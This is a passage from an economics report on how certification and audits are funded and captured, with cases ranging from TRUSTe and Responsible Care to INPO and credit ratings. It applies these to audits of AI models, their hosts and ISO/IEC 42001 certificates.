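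Klein (2009), in *Competitive Resale Price Maintenance in the Absence of Free Riding*, doubts that certification explains most actual cases of resale price maintenance. Many of the products already had famous brand names, so buyers had little need for a shop's approval. Manufacturers also cut off reputable discounters that sold good merchandise. And if selling in shabby shops harmed a product's image, the manufacturer could refuse to supply those shops instead of controlling prices.

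The jeans maker Levi Strauss shows how easily a company can find a respectable reason for a minimum price. Its economists told the FTC that customers were trying on jeans in full-service shops and then buying them from discounters without fitting rooms, but Klein points out that the discounters did have fitting rooms. The economist Sharon Oster thought that Levi Strauss had been paying for certification, although its jeans had their own reputation by the time of the case. She concluded that the FTC helped the company by ending a practice it no longer needed.

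Klein himself argues that manufacturers set minimum prices to pay shops for promoting their products. A manufacturer often gains much more than a shop does when the shop displays its product prominently or has sales staff recommend it. The manufacturer therefore has to reward the shop for doing so, and a discounter that cuts the price reduces what other shops earn from the product. If Klein is right, a prominent place on the shelf may show only that the manufacturer pays well for it, and customers would be wrong to take it as a judgement of quality.

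A minimum price can also serve a cartel, either of shops that press a manufacturer to impose it or of manufacturers that use it to support their own agreement. Overstreet suggests asking who first wanted the minimum price and whether it covers most competing brands, because shops gain little from fixing the price of one brand if customers can switch to another. This evidence can still mislead, since honest shops may be the first to notice free riding and complain to the manufacturer. *The Competitive Effects of Resale Price Maintenance* tested the rival explanations against data on companies that used the practice and found evidence of both cartels and more efficient distribution.

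Manufacturers can also harm themselves without a cartel. *Resale price maintenance and manufacturer competition for retail services* (Hunold and Muthers, 2012) models manufacturers who sell through the same shops. Each sets a minimum price so that shops will favour its product, but when all of them do it, every product is equally profitable to sell and the shops favour none. Prices are higher, and service may be no better or even worse.

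### A magazine's seal and an app store's badge

A seal on the product avoids the department store's problem. *Good Housekeeping*, an American magazine, introduced its seal in 1909. The magazine's laboratory evaluates products, and the maker of a product that passes may use the seal if it also buys advertising in the magazine. The seal stays on the product wherever it is sold, so the magazine does not lose income when a discounter sells the product for less.

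But advertisers are customers the magazine doesn't want to lose. Its promise to refund or replace a faulty product for a limited time gives it some reason to be strict, as does the risk of legal action. In 1939 the FTC accused the magazine's publisher, Hearst, of misleading readers with its guarantees, and ordered changes two years later. In 1969 a California appeal court held that a woman who had slipped in a pair of shoes carrying the seal could sue Hearst for negligently endorsing them.

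App stores have tried several arrangements at once. In 2019 Google founded the App Defense Alliance with three security firms, ESET, Lookout and Zimperium, to scan Android apps for malicious code before they reached Google Play. The store arranges this scan and can reject an app that fails. The alliance later added a voluntary review, in which a developer pays an approved laboratory to test an app against a published security standard. An app that passes can show a badge in its store listing, and developers who decline the review can still list their apps without the badge.

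Google is stricter about apps that read people's Gmail. From 2019 it required many of them to pass an outside security assessment, which it then expected to cost the developer $15,000 to $75,000 or more. Google later introduced cheaper forms of assessment. A developer that refuses can lose access to Gmail data, which an email app needs, and can't easily go elsewhere because only Google can grant that access. A department store had less power over a coat's maker, because customers could buy the same coat at another shop.

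These arrangements differ in who pays. The store pays for its own scan and can recover the cost from its commission on sales, as long as developers don't use the store to win customers' trust and then take payment elsewhere. For the badge and the Gmail assessment, the developer pays the tester directly. This funding is more secure, but it makes the tester depend on the firms it tests.

### Why a platform may prefer an inaccurate checkmark

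The sellers discussed so far wanted to certify honestly but struggled to pay for it. A platform that sells certificates, however, may earn more if some of them are wrong. In November 2022, Twitter (now X) began selling the checkmark that had previously marked verified accounts. The European Commission said this deceived users and in December 2025 fined X €120 million, partly over the checkmark.

*Selling Certification, Content Moderation, and Attention* (Bar-Isaac, Deb and Mitchell, 2025) models a platform that can tell good posts from bad ones at no cost, although its readers cannot. The platform sells views and certificates to the people who write the posts. Readers know what share of the posts with a given certificate are good, and they give those posts more attention when the share is higher. Writers of bad posts will also pay to be read. If the platform gives some of them the same certificate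 as writers of good posts, it collects their money, but readers trust the certificate less and writers of good posts will pay less for it.

Let λ be the share of posts with the certificate that are good, and suppose that readers' attention is proportional to it. For each view of a good post, the platform then earns

φλ + (1 − λ) − γ/λ

before it pays the cost of finding a reader who is interested in that post. Here φ is what the platform can extract from the author of a good post for a fully attentive view. It is less than the view is worth to the author, because the platform doesn't know how much each author would pay. The middle term is the money from authors of bad posts. The last is the advertising income that the platform gives up by showing posts instead of advertisements, with γ the loss per view.

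With γ at 0.25, the formula gives these earnings for three good authors.

| What the platform can extract per view (φ) | Earnings if the certificate is always right (λ = 1) | Earnings if 62.5% of certified posts are good (λ = 0.625) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.475 |

The platform therefore sells an accurate certificate to the author who pays most and a diluted one to the other two. It also becomes more willing to dilute certificates when advertising pays less, because showing bad posts then costs it less. Bar-Isaac and colleagues suggest that falling advertising prices may help explain decisions like Twitter's.

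The first row of the table shows why they do not simply recommend that regulators require certificates to be accurate. If the certificate always had to be right, the platform would lose money on the author in that row and would not show the post, even though it is good. Under the diluted certificate, the post gets some readers because bad posts subsidise it. Readers see a wider range of good posts, but also more bad ones.

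Which effect is larger depends on how much good authors can pay. Suppose the value good authors place on attention is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cost of finding one more interested reader for a post rises in proportion to the readers it already has. If the platform may choose the best λ for each author, the total attention that readers give to good posts is exactly the same as under accurate certificates. The platform earns more, and readers as a group neither gain nor lose. Readers can gain when most good authors can pay only a little, but an accuracy rule looks better when most can pay a lot.

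The result transfers only partly to AI. A company that hosts AI models would have to pay to find out which ones are safe, whereas the platform in the economic model already knows which posts are good. A bad post wastes the reader's time in the basic model and harms the reader in Bar-Isaac and colleagues' extension, but an unsafe AI model may harm people who never used it. That harm would not reduce what customers pay the host, so the host would have even less reason to keep its certificate accurate. The case for tolerating some inaccuracy is therefore much weaker for dangerous capabilities than for posts, though it may partly apply to minor faults in models from small developers.

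### When two hosts serve the same model

Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's model catalogue let customers use models from many developers. Hugging Face hosts models that people can download and run themselves. Many of these models are *open-weight*, which means the developer has published the weights and other companies can serve the model too. A host that tests the models it lists faces the same problem as a department store that tests the goods it sells.

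Suppose a host considers spending $500,000 to test an open-weight model before listing it. Tests of the model itself, such as whether it can help someone plan a cyberattack, would cost $300,000. The other $200,000 would pay for tests of the host's own filters, monitoring and security. If the host lists the model, everyone can see that it passed, and a second host can then serve the same weights without testing them and charge less.

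The second host can't benefit from all of the first host's testing, because it doesn't run the first host's filters, and a model can behave differently with other instructions, tools or filters. So the first host can charge for the tests of its own service. If 200 business customers would each pay an extra $1,500 for tested safeguards, it collects $300,000. That covers the $200,000 for those tests but not the full $500,000 for testing both the safeguards and the model. The first host therefore does best to test its own safeguards and leave the model untested. The second host's customers are even worse off if they assume that any tests by the first host would apply to a service with different filters.

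Five hosts in the same position could solve this by splitting the $300,000 cost of testing the model. Each would pay $60,000 of the $100,000 it had left over. But as with the five developers, each would prefer that the other four paid, which they could still afford to do at $75,000 each.

The retail remedies don't suit open-weight models. A coat manufacturer can set a minimum price or refuse to supply a shop because it controls the supply of its coats. A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence has given up that control. It could instead keep the weights private and let a single host serve the model, which would stop other hosts from using the test for free. But customers would then have only one supplier, with no competition on price. Outside researchers, whose work also helps show whether the model is safe, could no longer run and examine it themselves.

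The problem is smaller when the developer keeps its weights private and chooses its hosts. The developer earns money from the model through every host, so it has more reason to pay for testing than any single host. It can commission one audit of the model and share the result with all of them, though each host still has to check its own safeguards.

Klein's point about famous brands also applies here. A hospital may be reassured to find an unfamiliar small developer's model in Amazon's catalogue, but it probably does not need Amazon's approval to consider a model from OpenAI or Google. A host's judgement therefore adds most for obscure developers. For the gravest risks, however, the audits that matter most are those of the companies with the most capable models, and buyers already know those companies.

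Hosts may also sell their own products. Marvel asks why a shop whose recommendation matters so much would not recommend its own brand. The department store chain Neiman Marcus tried this and found that its customers preferred established brands, so it pressed suppliers for exclusive merchandise instead. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all make AI models and also host other companies' models. Any of them could use a demanding test to keep out a rival's model, or an easy one to let in its own. An outside auditor working to a published standard would make both harder.

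### Refusing to list or buy without an audit

A host could refuse to list a model until the developer submits an independent audit, as Google does for apps that read Gmail. The developer would pay for the audit, and the host would only have to check the certificate instead of testing the model itself.

Whether this works depends on how much the developer needs that host. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and a developer earns $4 million a year in profit from a model. A host responsible for a tenth of that profit can threaten to take away only $400,000, so the developer moves to another host. A host responsible for half can threaten to take away $2 million, so the developer pays for the audit. A host with enough market power to enforce the rule should therefore also worry competition authorities. Several smaller hosts could adopt the rule together, but an agreement among competitors to turn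 suppliers away may also bring legal trouble. A developer that sells mainly through its own website can ignore the rule even if every host adopts it.

Large buyers can also require audits through their purchasing rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the most advanced AI they buy, with the strictest requirements where the stakes are high, as in health and defence. Such a requirement gives the developer a direct reason to pay for an audit, even if no other customer asks for one. Governments also have more reason than most private buyers to ask about dangers to third parties, because they answer to the people who might be harmed.

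However, the contract must be large enough to justify buying an audit. Suppose that three developers with equal chances compete for a contract that would bring the winner $6 million in profit. Each can expect $2 million on average, so bidding is worthwhile even if it requires an audit costing $1 million. With ten bidders, the average falls to $600,000, and a developer with no other use for the audit would not bid. The government could avoid this by requiring an audit only from the winner, before anyone uses the system. It could also accept an audit that a developer had already shown to another public body, so that developers would not need a new one for each contract.

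Buyers can free ride on each other too. A hospital that insists on an audit may pay a higher price to cover it, while the next hospital gets the same audited model without asking. This makes purchasing rules more promising for national governments and large groups of buyers than for a single hospital. A ministry could require an audit of the whole company or only of the version it uses. The broader requirement would benefit more people, but developers would resist it more, and the ministry would pay for protection that mostly goes to others.

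Timing is another difficulty, because no developer has yet claimed an AAL-2 audit. A ministry that required one now might have nobody to buy from and would probably waive the rule. It could start by requiring the least demanding level and announce a date for the next, so that auditors would also know how many customers to expect before they spend money on designing tests.

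## Marks reserved for paying members: TRUSTe, Responsible Care and ISO 42001

Firms that don't have to buy an audit can form a club, pay for checks out of its fees and let only members that pass display its mark. The mark turns part of the industry's shared reputation into a club good, because firms that don't pay or don't pass can't use it. In the example of the five developers, an audit was worth buying once the audited firm kept three eighths of the benefit. Whether a real mark makes audits worth buying depends on whether buyers notice it, whether its standard keeps any firms out, and whether its owner withdraws it from members that stop meeting the standard.

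### What makes a mark worth paying for

Suppose an audit and a mark together cost $1 million, and each hospital that looks for the mark will pay $50,000 more for a model that carries it. The developer then needs 20 such hospitals to recover the cost. Hospitals that don't look for the mark pay nothing extra, no matter how much safer the audit makes them.

The standard matters because a mark is evidence of care only if careful firms are more likely to hold it than careless ones. Suppose 80 of 100 developers are careful. If all 100 hold the mark, a buyer who sees it faces a 20% chance of dealing with a careless developer. If the 80 careful developers and only five careless ones hold it, the chance falls to 6%. But if all 20 careless developers hold it and only half of the careful ones do, the chance rises to 33%, and buyers would do better to choose a developer without the mark.

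Expulsion matters because no examination is perfect. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a certifier that observes an AI agent's risk with random error. Suppose the certifier passes any agent that scores 50 or less, and the certifier's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An agent whose true risk is 60 then passes about 16% of the time. If the agent can reapply after each failure and the errors are unrelated, it has about an even chance of passing within four attempts. Lowering the limit would make the certifier fail more safe agents, and an agent whose true risk is 45 already fails about 31% of the time. *Delegation Rights* therefore argues for monitoring, liability and suspension after certification.

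### The privacy seal that weak websites bought

TRUSTe began certifying websites in the late 1990s and eventually charged them up to $7,999 a year for its privacy seal. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it, using a sample of about 529,000 of the most visited websites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

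| Group of websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. His explanation is that untrustworthy sites were more likely to seek the seal and had little trouble getting it. He doesn't claim that the seal made anyone behave worse.

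TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name had left the programme, and that a third was on its customer list by mistake. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe had a point, since a site can keep its privacy promises and still send people hundreds of emails a week. But many people probably took the seal as a sign of general honesty, which SiteAdvisor's tests did roughly measure.

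TRUSTe asked little of applicants. At first a site only had to have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed. Some later rules, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails, repeated what the law or the credit card networks already required. TRUSTe also relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

A seal like this can attract dishonest sites. Suppose it costs $5,000. An honest shop gains only $4,000 from it, because most customers already trust the shop. A site that secretly sells its users' addresses gains $15,000, because the seal reassures suspicious users. If the certifier doesn't stop the site from selling addresses, only the dishonest site buys the seal. If the certifier does stop it, and those sales are worth $20,000, the dishonest site stays away. Customers can then rely on the seal, which may raise its value to the honest shop above $5,000.

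TRUSTe also rarely expelled anyone. Edelman cites a company fact sheet that listed two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

Edelman suggests that some users are slow to learn that a seal has become less reliable, so the good reputation of its first members can benefit later, worse ones for years. Other users may never learn. He found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 that held the seal in January 1998, but 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006 were untrustworthy. These figures may exaggerate the decline, because he judged past members by their recent behaviour, and some early offenders may have since reformed or closed.

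The rival seal in the table came from BBBOnLine, an arm of the Better Business Bureau. Applicants had to belong to the bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Its members look better than TRUSTe's, but there were only three failures, so their advantage over other sites could be chance, and Edelman's estimate for the more complex sites suggests a disadvantage. Few sites bought the seal. BBBOnLine reported a total of 631 certificates, had a backlog because each application took so much work, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

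### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

Chemical companies wanted a common code because the public no longer told them apart. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made all its members adopt it. This was unusual. Nash notes that companies can get many of a trade association's benefits, such as lobbying, without joining, and that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

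Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, but each decided how much and which kind, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members also graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

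King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the pollution reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They measured whether each facility released more or less than expected for its size and sector.

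In 1990, Responsible Care's members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more for their size and sector. Large, well-known firms have the most to lose from their industry's bad reputation, and looking responsible is most useful to heavy polluters. After 1990, members reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members.

The slower progress might reflect some lasting difference between members and non-members that the data did not capture. Members may, for example, have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier at the start. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak evidence, though, because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement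 than that membership slowed it down.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990 than before. The members' improvement did not speed up, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the public's attention to the firms outside it. If so, the non-members did not free-ride on the program, and the members may have bought protection from scrutiny that would have made them improve.

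King and Lenox also ask why self-regulation has worked better in some fisheries. Fishermen who take too many fish soon have none left to catch, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through public opinion. The chemical association could therefore help its members by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. An AI industry body faces the same temptation when the people at risk are not the developers' customers. The chemical association later made compliance and auditing compulsory, a change that Basta, writing in the trade press, called remarkable.

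### Nuclear inspectors with an insurer behind them

In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded a much stricter club, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect one another's plants. It works alongside the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO describes its own methods in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. Its 22 members pay dues averaging roughly $5 million each, which cover most of its budget of about $110 million. Dues depend on how many sites and reactors a member has, so INPO loses no dues by giving a member a bad score.

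About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant, and INPO monitors the plant's data between visits. If inspectors find a serious gap, INPO records the gap and its causes and works with the plant to close it, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). If the company doesn't respond, INPO contacts its chief executive, then its board, and may suspend its membership.

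INPO keeps its scores secret so that plant staff will speak frankly. Electricity buyers never see the scores, so INPO doesn't need them to notice a mark. Members let INPO send its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the insurer they own together, and a bad evaluation can raise a plant's premium. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it also makes sure the regulator, the NRC, hears about it. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

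INPO didn't start out with this much authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then made it stronger, according to Wallace's *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011). Wallace, a former utility executive, reports that a typical plant ran at 63% of its capacity in the 1980s and 91% around 2011, and that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year per plant to none. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the trade association NEI, credits the improvement to INPO and also to a strong regulator, the regulator's closer focus on the largest risks, and the utilities' own safety culture.

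People disagree about why members listened. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the involvement of chief executives and candid private reviews, and explicitly not federal authority or penalties. King and Lenox, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, put more weight on the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that there were few nuclear operators and regulation limited competition between them. Both accounts could be right, because a chief executive has more reason to care about a private review if an insurer reads it and a regulator may hear of it.

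Members also gain directly from safer plants. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Jeff Place of INPO says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. If he is right, avoiding one every two years would cover the average member's dues. Companies that have never run a reactor haven't had this benefit. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers, although an accident at any of them could hurt the whole industry.

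The average INPO member pays about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect the most thorough AI audits to cost, so the largest AI developers could afford to fund a similar body. Giving them an insurer and a regulator that act on its inspectors' findings would be harder.

### Whether an industry body or an NGO should set the standard

A trade association has reasons to set an easier standard than a non-governmental organisation (NGO) would. *The Choice of Certifier in Endogenous Markets* (Bizzotto and Harstad, 2023) models the effects of this difference. In the model, firms first decide whether to enter a market and how much to invest in their ability to produce quality, and the certifier then sets the standard. An NGO that cares about quality and about harm to outsiders sets a demanding standard, which leaves firms little profit. Few firms therefore enter, but those that do invest heavily.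 An association that cares mainly about its members' profits sets a lenient standard, so more firms enter and each invests less.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a certified model earns its developer 20. Meeting the association's standard costs 8, and meeting the NGO's standard costs 18, or 12 if the developer has already spent 3 on better safety engineering. Under the association's standard, that engineering would save only 1, so developers don't invest in it and each keeps 12. Under the NGO's standard, each developer invests and keeps 5. If five potential developers would have to pay 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 respectively to enter the market, all five enter under the association's standard but only the first two under the NGO's.

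In the model, which certifier is better for society depends on the harm to outsiders, the value of investment and the value of having more firms. The gravest risks from AI involve large harm to outsiders, which favours the NGO. But a demanding standard might leave only two or three companies in the market, which would raise prices for buyers. An NGO also can't make companies apply for a voluntary mark.

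The nuclear industry runs INPO, whose standards go beyond the law. This is consistent with the model, because an accident at one nuclear plant can cost every other operator a lot of money, so even a body that cared only about its members' profits would have reason to be strict. An association of AI developers might be strict about failures that would discredit all of them, but lenient about harm that the public would never trace to an AI model.

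### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies already buy certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's *management system* for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for deciding how to build or use AI. Auditors check, for example, whether the company assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, keeps records about its data, and corrects problems it finds. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a company can get a certificate without any outside test of what its models can do. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. AIUC-1, a newer standard linked to insurance, adds tests of AI products themselves.

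The standards bodies write the standard, and private certification firms issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies can vouch for the firms' competence. The company chooses and pays its certifier, which normally returns each year and renews the certificate after three years. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering its Bedrock service in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, issued both.

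The certificate has one clear advantage over early Responsible Care, because an outside auditor checks the company's claims and can withdraw the certificate. But like Responsible Care, it covers procedures and lets the company set most of its own targets. *AI Certification* (2021), written before the standard existed, assessed how well different kinds of certificate achieve their purpose and gave third-party certificates for organisations a middling rating. Such assessments can encourage a company to think about its systems as a whole, but their criteria may not suit that company.

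No published study appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 changes what buyers choose or how AI companies behave. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) states that certification reassures buyers and investors, but its precedent is NanoDefine, a European project on identifying nanomaterials. Companies pay for the certificate, which suggests they expect to gain from it, perhaps because large customers ask for it. But hundreds of websites also renewed TRUSTe's seal every year, so companies paying for a certificate is weak evidence that it deserves trust.

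Research on older management standards is more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that American facilities certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Levine and Toffel (2010) found that Californian companies certified under ISO 9001, the quality management standard, increased their sales faster than similar companies without it. Both studies had the difficult task of separating the effect of certification from existing differences between companies that seek it and those that don't.

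A similar comparison would be harder for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. To find out whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI companies safer, researchers would need comparable incident records or test results from companies with and without the certificate.

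## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: credit ratings, Gujarat factories and New York hiring software

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its certifier. This arrangement, called *auditee-pays*, deals with one of the two problems of certification, funding, by charging a firm that gains from the result. But it also gives the certifier a reason to keep that firm happy. Economists call it *capture* when a certifier bends its verdict to please whoever pays it or grants it access. Auditee-pays is common in accounting, credit rating and factory inspection, so AI companies and their auditors can learn from the long record in those fields.

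### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed why a monopoly certifier might prefer to tell buyers very little, even if it never lies. In the earlier example, five developers have models worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to buyers, who pay the average of 60 when they can't tell the models apart. A certifier with no competitors and no costs offers the same certificate to any developer that pays 40. Buyers assume that a developer without a certificate has the worst model, so refusing would cut a developer's price from 60 to 20, and all five pay. The certifier makes 200, while buyers still pay 60 for every model and know no more than before. If it had sold truthful grades at a single price, it could have made at most 90, from three developers paying 30 each.

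Lizzeri's result depends on strong assumptions. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that his certifier has to charge the same price for every certificate, and that every sale in his model would go ahead even without certification. When buyers can't judge quality and good products leave the market as a result, a certifier can make money by revealing enough to keep them on it. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything.

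How a certifier charges also affects how much buyers learn. The certifier of the five developers could publish honest grades and charge 80 for the top grade, then 60, 40, 20 and nothing. It would still make 200, but buyers would now know each developer's true grade. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove more generally that a certifier can earn the same maximum profit with a flat fee as with fees that rise with the grade, but that to earn it with a flat fee, the certifier has to make its grades less informative.

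This result is awkward because regulators often recommend flat fees. A certifier that earns more for a higher grade has an obvious reason to give one, and Pollrich and Strausz note that credit rating agencies commonly charged this way before the financial crisis. A flat fee removes that incentive but may produce a vaguer certificate. Pollrich and Strausz assume that the certifier can't be corrupted, so their result doesn't support fees that depend on the grade, but it does suggest that anyone who imposes a flat fee on AI auditors should also decide what the audit report must disclose.

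Stahl and Strausz find that making buyers pay can leave them knowing less, although it seems a more natural remedy because they are the ones who need the information. When developers pay, a missing certificate is a bad sign, as in the unravelling argument. If a hospital has to pay for an inspection, it learns nothing unless it orders one. It won't order one every time, because if all hospitals did, no developer would try to pass off an unreliable model and the inspections would be a waste of money. So hospitals inspect only some of the time, and some developers try to sell them unreliable models.

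A certifier paid by buyers also makes more money when buyers are unsure. Suppose a hospital can buy a model for 70 that is worth 100 if it is reliable and 40 if it isn't. If the odds are even, the hospital would pay up to 15 for an inspection, because half the time it would avoid a loss of 30. If it were already 90% sure that the model was reliable, it would pay at most 3. In Stahl and Strausz's model, the certifier therefore sets the fee that leaves the market least informed. They allow one exception, which matters for public funding. Buyer-paid inspection can be better for society if a subsidy lets buyers pay less than the inspection costs to carry out.

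They set capture aside, although they consider it a primary concern. They think changing the payer wouldn't remove it, because the maker of a bad product wants to bribe the certifier no matter who ordered the certificate. Certifiers also often depend on the seller to supply what they examine. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer testing body with state funding, used to order products from their makers. It caught a maker tampering with them and now buys them in shops. An AI auditor can test the public version of a model without asking the developer, but a deeper audit depends on what the developer supplies.

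### What a certifier stands to lose

Roland Strausz showed in 2005 that a certifier refuses a bribe only if the future income it would lose by being caught is worth more than the bribe. The usual reply to worries about capture, that a certifier wouldn't risk its reputation for one client, is true only when this condition holds.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year and discounts future income at 10%, so its future profits are worth $2 million today. A developer would gain $5 million by launching a flawed model on time. Even if the auditor were certain to be caught and lose all its future profits, it would be better off accepting a $3 million bribe. It would have to make at least $500,000 a year to have no reason to accept any bribe the developer would be willing to pay, and more if it might not be caught. Honest certification therefore has to be profitable. Strausz found that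 it may require a price even higher than a monopolist would choose if bribery were impossible.

He also found that it favours a single certifier. If two auditors split the market, each has half as much to lose, but the bribe is as large as before. This conflicts with Lizzeri's finding that competition can make certifiers disclose more. A monopolist may be secure enough to tell buyers little, but adding many competitors may leave each certifier earning too little to refuse a bribe.

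Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* finds a similar conflict, which he calls the certification paradox. New certifiers need years to earn trust, and switching is costly for customers. These barriers protect the income that gives certifiers a reason to be honest, but they also protect certifiers that have become careless. If switching would cost an auditor's customers $300,000, the auditor can cut corners until they are losing nearly that much. Managers are especially slow to switch because hiring a famous certifier protects them from blame if something goes wrong, even when they suspect that a newcomer would do better work.

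Barnett's examples fit this, though they don't prove it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after failing to stop the fraud at its client Enron, but by 2012 no new firm had joined the few that audit large public companies. The established bond raters had also gained no significant new rival after the 2008 crisis. He doubts the obvious legal remedies would help much. Making it easier to become a certifier would shrink the income that keeps certifiers honest, and heavy liability may drive them out of the business.

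He is more hopeful about nonprofits, partnerships and mutual firms, because their rules or structure limit how much money owners and managers can take out. Most leading certifiers of consumer and industrial goods have one of these forms. Nearly all the leading financial certifiers gave them up in the years before the 2008 crisis, which suggests the change may have mattered, though much else in finance changed over those years. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits, which reduces the temptation to sell a verdict for profit, but a nonprofit can still fear losing the client that pays its staff.

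### Credit ratings after issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. For decades the American agencies sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings with others who hadn't paid, a free-rider problem that charging the issuers solved.

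Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from those of Moody's. The increase was among bonds expected to bring in larger fees or with weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from giving higher ratings.

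Comparing both agencies' ratings of the same bonds is a strong design, because a recession or a change in the kind of companies that borrow should affect both. But the study relies on one switch by one agency, and S&P might have changed its methods for another reason at about the same time, though the pattern across bonds makes that less likely. The study is good evidence that who pays influences the ratings, but weaker evidence that the earlier ratings were more accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before.

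Before 2008, banks that bundled home loans into securities could also choose which agency rated each deal, and they sought the top rating, AAA. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how a bank would go to a more compliant agency if an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA. An agency that refused to give the rating lost business immediately, while any penalty for leniency would come only years later. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $860 million.

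This kind of shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a security too highly, independently of the others. A bank that can see all three opinions before choosing one will find at least one that is too high about 49% of the time. The chance is greater for complicated securities, on which honest analysts disagree more. AI evaluators disagree about many things, so a developer that could privately try several and publish one report would have the same advantage.

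More competition doesn't seem to have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more market share, and that their ratings predicted default less well. Strausz's argument implies this result, since a rival reduces the future income that an agency stands to lose by being lenient.

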